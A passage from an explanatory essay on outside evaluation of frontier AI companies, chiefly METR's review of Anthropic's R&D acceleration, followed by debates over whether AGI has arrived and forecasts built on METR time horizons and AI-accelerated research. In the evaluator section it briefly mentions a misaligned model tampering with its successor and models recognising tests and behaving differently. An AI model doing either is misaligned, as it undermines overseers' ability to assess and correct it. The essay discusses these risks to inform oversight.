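METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A reviewer who only voted yes or no on the conclusion couldn't have conveyed that Anthropic was apparently right about the risk but hadn't shown it.

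### What outsiders need to see

For that review, METR had access to non-public material that most people will never see. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of this material could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

Outside evaluators cannot adequately assess the risks of an AI system by testing only the released model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time, such as by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's own practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

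In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and heads of other AI companies backed the idea. Six days later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The letter sets five conditions:

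- Evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no owner, significant other business or results-dependent payment linking them to the company.
- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and evidence. Companies may redact only for a limited time, to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
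- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive customer data.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators report at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

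Access alone doesn't show that a system can be trusted, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. A lawyer could spend a month with the firm's model and all its logs, but she wouldn't learn its error rate if she never compared a summary with the lease it summarized. She needs a method that could produce a bad result for the firm. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

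Evaluators disagree about whether evaluations should start from developers' safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state safety claims and outsiders try to verify or falsify them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that this is premature because companies' current claims are too vague to verify and leave out important questions. She would rather have evaluators investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers could draw their own conclusions and judge whether an evaluator was competent or too friendly to the company. The two approaches can work together, since an investigation may uncover a hazard that no claim mentions, and a precise claim helps evaluators decide what to measure.

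OpenAI's first agreements, signed in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, fall short of the letter in some respects. Mowshowitz welcomes them but says they don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

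It is hard for outside evaluators to be independent of the companies they evaluate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges objects most strongly to how close METR is to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Perhaps the least serious objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

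These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but they give readers a reason to want the evidence as well as the verdict.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing. If AI speeds up the development of its successors, people have less time to check each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

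METR had access to extensive information, including training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance, according to its own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR therefore depended on the accuracy of the company's records. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

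Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised them. One basis for this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The published figures from Bot Mutiny and Brinsa depend heavily on how METR did the analysis:

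| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the change.

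METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so if the overall rate had doubled, Anthropic would have worked at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was much less sure of this split, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on it. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but Brinsa points out that this doesn't mean better models arrive 12 times as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

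All these results concern tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR cautioned that messier work might not have sped up as much. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

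### What a reader can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

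Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but it is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. A reader who accepts the figure of about two therefore largely trusts METR's judgement of evidence that METR can't show.

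Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be useful to its rivals. But the redactions also protect its commercial position, and a reader can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Even so, the assessment gave the public information it wouldn't otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had written in its public risk report that the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR said that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe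 from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

That criticism is some evidence of METR's independence, but less than it seems, because Amodei had already warned publicly about acceleration and so the finding partly supported Anthropic's own message. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

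The terms had at least improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of a smaller review published two weeks earlier. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. By November METR had an explicit right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

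### Whether the law should require outside testing

Much of this testing is voluntary. By October 2026 Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI cites the same accord for its November agreements. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them since August 2025, but lets developers do this themselves. A voluntary code published in July 2025 commits its signatories to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to involve any.

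The main argument for requiring outside evaluation by law is that a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when the findings become inconvenient. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. A legal duty would also cover companies that never volunteered. Cotra thinks lasting safety will probably require the whole industry to follow shared standards, including across borders.

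But she thinks nobody yet knows enough to write those standards. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. A law that named particular tests could allow developers to release models on the strength of those scores. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect companies than people. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so a sudden requirement for outside evaluation might lead companies to hire whichever evaluators were available and undemanding.

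A law could avoid some of this by guaranteeing evaluators access and the right to publish while letting them choose the tests. It could also let a public body read what companies redact. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for METR's full report. Officials with the right expertise could then check the estimate against the evidence METR found most informative, without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

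## Whether human-level AI already exists

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang gave no definition, and that Nvidia had sold the chips used for Astra and invested $30 billion in OpenAI.

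AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no test of AGI is generally accepted. People can therefore agree on what Astra does and still disagree about whether Brockman and Huang are right. They differ over which abilities count, whom the system has to match, and whether it must keep learning after training.

### Passing for a person

In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* explains. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, according to the university's Erika Johnson. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50%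 of the time, so the judges found the model more convincing than the real people.

A judge can ask questions that take some reasoning, but the test doesn't require reasoning. It requires even less learning, since the machine can discard the whole conversation as soon as it ends.

### Levels and domains

According to *AGI Defined*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google proposed rating AI systems by how wide a range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the ratings compare systems with people who have the relevant skill. "Competent" AGI would match the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI would match the 90th percentile. This is a fairer comparison than with people picked at random, because employers hire people who have the skill, such as Finnish speakers to translate Finnish. In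 a 2025 update, Morris and colleagues still rated AI as "emerging", one level below competent.

Their tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. Todd counts learning from experience as one of these, so a model that reasons well but can't learn this way has a gap. The scheme doesn't specify how many gaps would disqualify a model.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses a theory that psychologists built from a century of data on human ability tests. The theory divides cognition into broad abilities, and the paper makes ten of them worth 10 points each.

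| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The table lists reasoning and learning in separate rows. One of the reasoning tasks is to use feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards. The learning row covers storage tasks, which check whether the system retains what it has learned, for example by asking it to recall yesterday's conversation or to format a balance sheet the way the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 improved a great deal on the reasoning tasks but not at all on the storage tasks.

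Developers can partly hide this weakness by giving a model a very long prompt that contains everything it needs, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and argue that they fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated context. If a lawyer tells a new colleague on Monday how the firm words its notice clauses, the colleague will still know on Friday, whereas a model will know only if a person or a piece of software gives it the instruction again.

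The total score is easier to criticise than the profile of ten scores behind it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new can be generally intelligent, however well it scores for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence in another. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

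The definition also leaves some doubt about how to run the tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify whether performance after prompting is enough to pass. A model that applies last week's correction only when the user reminds it might pass or fail, depending on the examiner.

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models that Brockman and Huang were talking about had no official score. Google DeepMind researchers proposed another ten-part scheme in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that this scheme also lists learning, memory and reasoning as separate faculties.

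### The case that it has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth within them. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases: people have general intelligence, and pocket calculators don't.

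Their main argument is about evidence. We can't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we infer it from their conversation and from the problems they solve. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. Chen, Belkin and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines. They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarises:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test.
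2. Expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
3. Superhuman performance, such as revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that leading models had already reached the first two tiers. Almost nobody reaches the third, and we don't require people to reach it, be perfect, or master every subject before we call them intelligent.

They also answer a series of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes or describes.

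| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently |
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Models have no goals of their own | An oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent |
| Models have no picture of the world | They need only be able to predict what would happen if things were different |
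| Models need far more data than children do | A chess master who took ten years to get there is as good as one who took a year |

The first two answers work well against anyone who treats a single weakness as disqualifying. The answer about chess is less convincing because it addresses slow learning, while the more serious complaint is that a model largely stops learning. The master who needed ten years can still learn a new opening next week and use it next month.

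In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed a shift in the argument. If AGI means doing almost all the tasks that humans can do, it is defined by comparison with humans, so its defenders can't easily dismiss a demand for missing human abilities as anthropocentric. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the argument moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A disembodied alien might have general intelligence without matching people closely enough to meet the standard for AGI.

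### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who helped write the ten-domain definition, replied in *Nature* with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that its supporters have replaced this with high scores on tests. Developers train models on material that closely resembles the tests, so models that score well may not do as well on work that differs even slightly. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed even the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

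They add that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models rated the reliability of news sources much as human evaluators did. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

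If a model's process differs from ours in a way that matters, the model should fail at something a comparable person wouldn't, just as the pigeons would fail at almost any other question about the photographs. Finding such failures therefore supports Marcus and his co-authors' argument, and the argument weakens if the failures become hard to find.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, made an objection at Daily Nous that doesn't depend on failures. In principle, an enormous look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible message, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference has to use everything we know. A glance is enough to identify an apple in a grocery shop, but not if we know that someone has been stocking the shelves with convincing imitations. Because we know that a human speaker has a human brain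 and that engineers built the model to produce this kind of output, he considers the same behaviour weaker evidence of intelligence in the model.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) calls it circular to build a system to produce humanlike text and then accept that text as evidence of thought. This is a fair objection to the Turing test, but it has less force against a mathematical proof, which Lean's kernel accepts or rejects regardless of how human it sounds.

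Maudlin's point matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, even if they ignore the word "intelligence", because a model that passes a hard exam may lack abilities that any person who passed it would have.

### What the results of late 2026 change

Marcus and his co-authors gave little weight to the first open problems that AI solved. Models had solved some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but some of those had stayed open because few people had worked on them. The models also mostly searched through and recombined known techniques.

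OpenAI's models later proved the local smoothing conjecture and showed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. Specialists had worked on both problems for decades, so obscurity can't explain these results. The models also had no existing proofs to memorise. This answers critics who held that language models only repeat patterns from their training data and must fail on truly new problems. The models may still have recombined known techniques, but most human mathematicians do the same. Such proofs arguably belong in the third tier of the scheme proposed by Chen, Belkin and colleagues.

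New evidence about how AI systems handle unfamiliar situations also came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games run by the ARC Prize foundation. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played them first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. By November, the ARC Prize results page listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

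This is strong evidence against the claim that models can't adapt to anything new. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and ARC Prize had said beforehand that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Even within a single game, Astra did far worse when it had to manage its memory through notes. Its best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. Neither set-up tests whether Astra would remember the game a month later.

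Performance elsewhere was uneven. OpenAI's figures for Astra, which AGI Society collects, include 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A low score alone doesn't put a model below human level, since people might do badly on the same tasks. But few people who could do research mathematics would struggle with ordinary office software.

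An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Combining the best results of several systems may therefore describe a set of abilities that no single system has.

In early 2026 Todd listed things that AI still did worse than almost everyone, including managing work that takes more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with scammers, learning from experience over long periods, and knowing how sure to be. The first two are less clear-cut now that teams of agents have written the Fermat proof over 11 days and Astra can operate a computer fairly well. The last two still look like real gaps. Models learn little between releases, and agents' confidence has tracked their errors poorly, whereas human experts can usually say which parts of their answers to check.

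Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but people have odd gaps in their abilities too, and such a failure would rule out human-level AI in Astra's case only under a definition that allows no exceptions, like the one in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem.

Critics can also raise the standard as models improve. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses Marcus of doing this when he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet instead of the definition he had helped to write. Forrester argues that several of the tasks look closer to superintelligence. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed that completing at least eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

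The case Chen, Belkin and colleagues made for human-level AI in February 2026 was much stronger by December, judged by their standard. But a model that can't store new experience still falls short of 100% on the ten-domain standard, no matter how many conjectures it proves. The ten-domain standard is more useful to someone who wants to hand a job to an AI, because most jobs involve learning from recent mistakes.

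### What a declaration would have been worth

For a time, a large commercial agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been achieved. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to support its work on AGI, as Scientific American reports. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 the companies agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, according to statements quoted in Willison (2026). OpenAI therefore had a reason to want an early verdict, which Microsoft had a reason to delay.

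If such a panel had met in September 2026, it could have said yes by following Chen, Belkin and colleagues, or no by following Hendrycks and colleagues. Under the charter, it would have had to look at employment instead of cognition and decide what counts as valuable work. The two companies had also reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this kind of measure because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also make a fortune.

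In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it remained the same. Two months later they signed a new agreement without the AGI clause, The Decoder reports. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, regardless of technical progress.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance. Walsh agreed that it was a marketing term, but told Information Age that it still mattered to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

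## When human-level AI might arrive

Among forecasters who think human-level AI is still to come, some expect it in 2027 and others in the second half of the century. They disagree partly because they define it differently and partly because they use different evidence. Some extend the recent trend in what AI can do, some calculate how far AI could speed up its own development, and some survey experts. If the earliest forecasts are right, researchers have only a year or two to improve how they check such systems.

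### How METR fits a time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, which grades tasks by how long they take people. It did this for 228 software tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR usually had about four engineers attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it lacked valid measurements and used an expert's figure instead. It then ran each AI on the same tasks several times and recorded whether it succeeded, regardless of how long the AI took.

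AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same method to mathematical puzzles. Its formula is equivalent to

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*β*,

where *p* is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time *t*. The left side is the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

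An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. If *β* is 1, the AI reaches those odds on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours. If *β* is 0.5, an AI with the same 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of two and a half hours, a sixteenth of *h*, and can therefore be very different to work with.

Tasks that take people equally long can be easy or impossible for an AI, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on each task. Nguyen and Fithian studied sets of repeated runs and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. If chance alone separated repeated runs, about 60% should have been.

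### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that METR added to its tests in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

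METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, which analyses the previous version of the tests, had already calculated a tenfold increase per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and they could no longer expand it so quickly. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

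Suppose the trend continues. A working year has about 50 working weeks, and it takes 5.6 doublings to multiply something by 50. At 3.6 months each, that is about 20 months, so AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working year in the middle of 2028. Other assumptions give later dates, here with *β* equal to 1:

| Chance of completing a year-long task | Doubling time | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
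| 50% | 3.6 months | 20 | mid-2028 |
| 80% | 3.6 months | 27 | early 2029 |
| 50% | 7 months | 39 | early 2030 |
| 99% | 3.6 months | 44 | mid-2030 |

The 99% row is the least certain, because a curve fitted mainly around the middle is a poor guide to rare failures. But it shows that someone who needs a dependable system should expect to wait about two years longer than someone who can discard half the results.

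An AI with a time horizon of a working year might still fall short of human level, because METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. People spend much of a working year deciding what to do, and often nobody can score those decisions.

METR added tests of judgement for this reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored, finding none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved at designing evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5's designs were "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". But the update has too few judgement tasks to fit a trend, so forecasters have the best data on the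 work that is easiest to check. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in judgement tasks to remain hard to establish.

### How far the trend can be trusted

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data up to May 2026. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary, and their curve predicted success better. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was scarcely harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

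They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. The tasks they studied took people up to 30 hours, while the projection above runs from 40 hours to 2,000. In part of that range, difficulty may again rise little with task length, and models would progress quickly, or it may rise steeply and delay them for years.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the effect of errors in the human times, allowing for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times. In the worst case, the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. That factor is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the projected date by about four months. METR may also have given its harder tasks to better engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

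Individual results can be much noisier. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones available.

AI companies' records of their own work raise a bigger doubt. In November OpenAI published results on real research tasks that its employees had given to agents. Agents completed 46% of those that would have taken a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on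 inference, the running of trained models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's data and similar data from Google. By September, the benchmark-based estimate for the best models was 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam's central figures for real tasks were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark-based estimate was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the companies' data didn't include the best models. For comparable models, the ratios were 33 and 41.

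These ratios are also uncertain, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring them. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees hand over may be impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With *β* equal to 1, this cuts the measured 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. This large reduction would still explain only a fraction of a 33-fold gap.

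If the gap stays at 33-fold, which is five doublings, it would delay any milestone by 18 months. If it grows, AI is improving more slowly at real work than at benchmarks, and the delay could be much longer. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October, and Faisal reports that it roughly tripled. Four months of data are too few to settle whether the gap will keep growing, but the same figures for another year and from more companies would be very useful.

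### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending the trend on METR's chart in a straight line means assuming that progress continues at the recent rate. If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate, and dates projected from the trend would be too late.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern evidently needs a lot of supervision, given the 46% success rate on much shorter tasks. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to make overall progress rise more slowly than the amount of code its staff write or the number of experiments they run.

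METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before persuaded several forecasters that the feedback had begun. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from it to ask how much faster the researchers themselves must have become:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. The growth of computing power hadn't sped up, so better methods had to supply all the extra progress. If each used to contribute half, methods must now be improving three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for anything from two to three.
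2. To find better methods, developers need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a threefold increase in output from the same computing power takes nine times the labour. A twofold increase takes four times.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so they need still more labour to keep up the faster pace.

Cotra estimates the speed-up at around ten, but stresses how uncertain this is. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up at about twelve. If better models make researchers faster still, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

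The AI Futures Project, the group behind a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, also revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could have the best human researchers in the world. They tried several methods:

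| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research taste, their skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that each point on the Epoch index has brought | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
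| Extend staff members' own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters in the group now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

The dates agree well, but the methods aren't independent. Most rely on data from a single company, and the full model uses METR's estimate directly. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early, and outsiders can't check it properly because METR couldn't publish most of its best evidence. The group's own model had also done badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of this much AI-driven acceleration by November. The forecasters kept the model and discarded the runs that didn't fit, but admitted they couldn't say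 with confidence where it had gone wrong. Their new dates should be read more as a sign of how seriously informed people took the METR report than as five separate measurements.

### Whether computing power will hold research back

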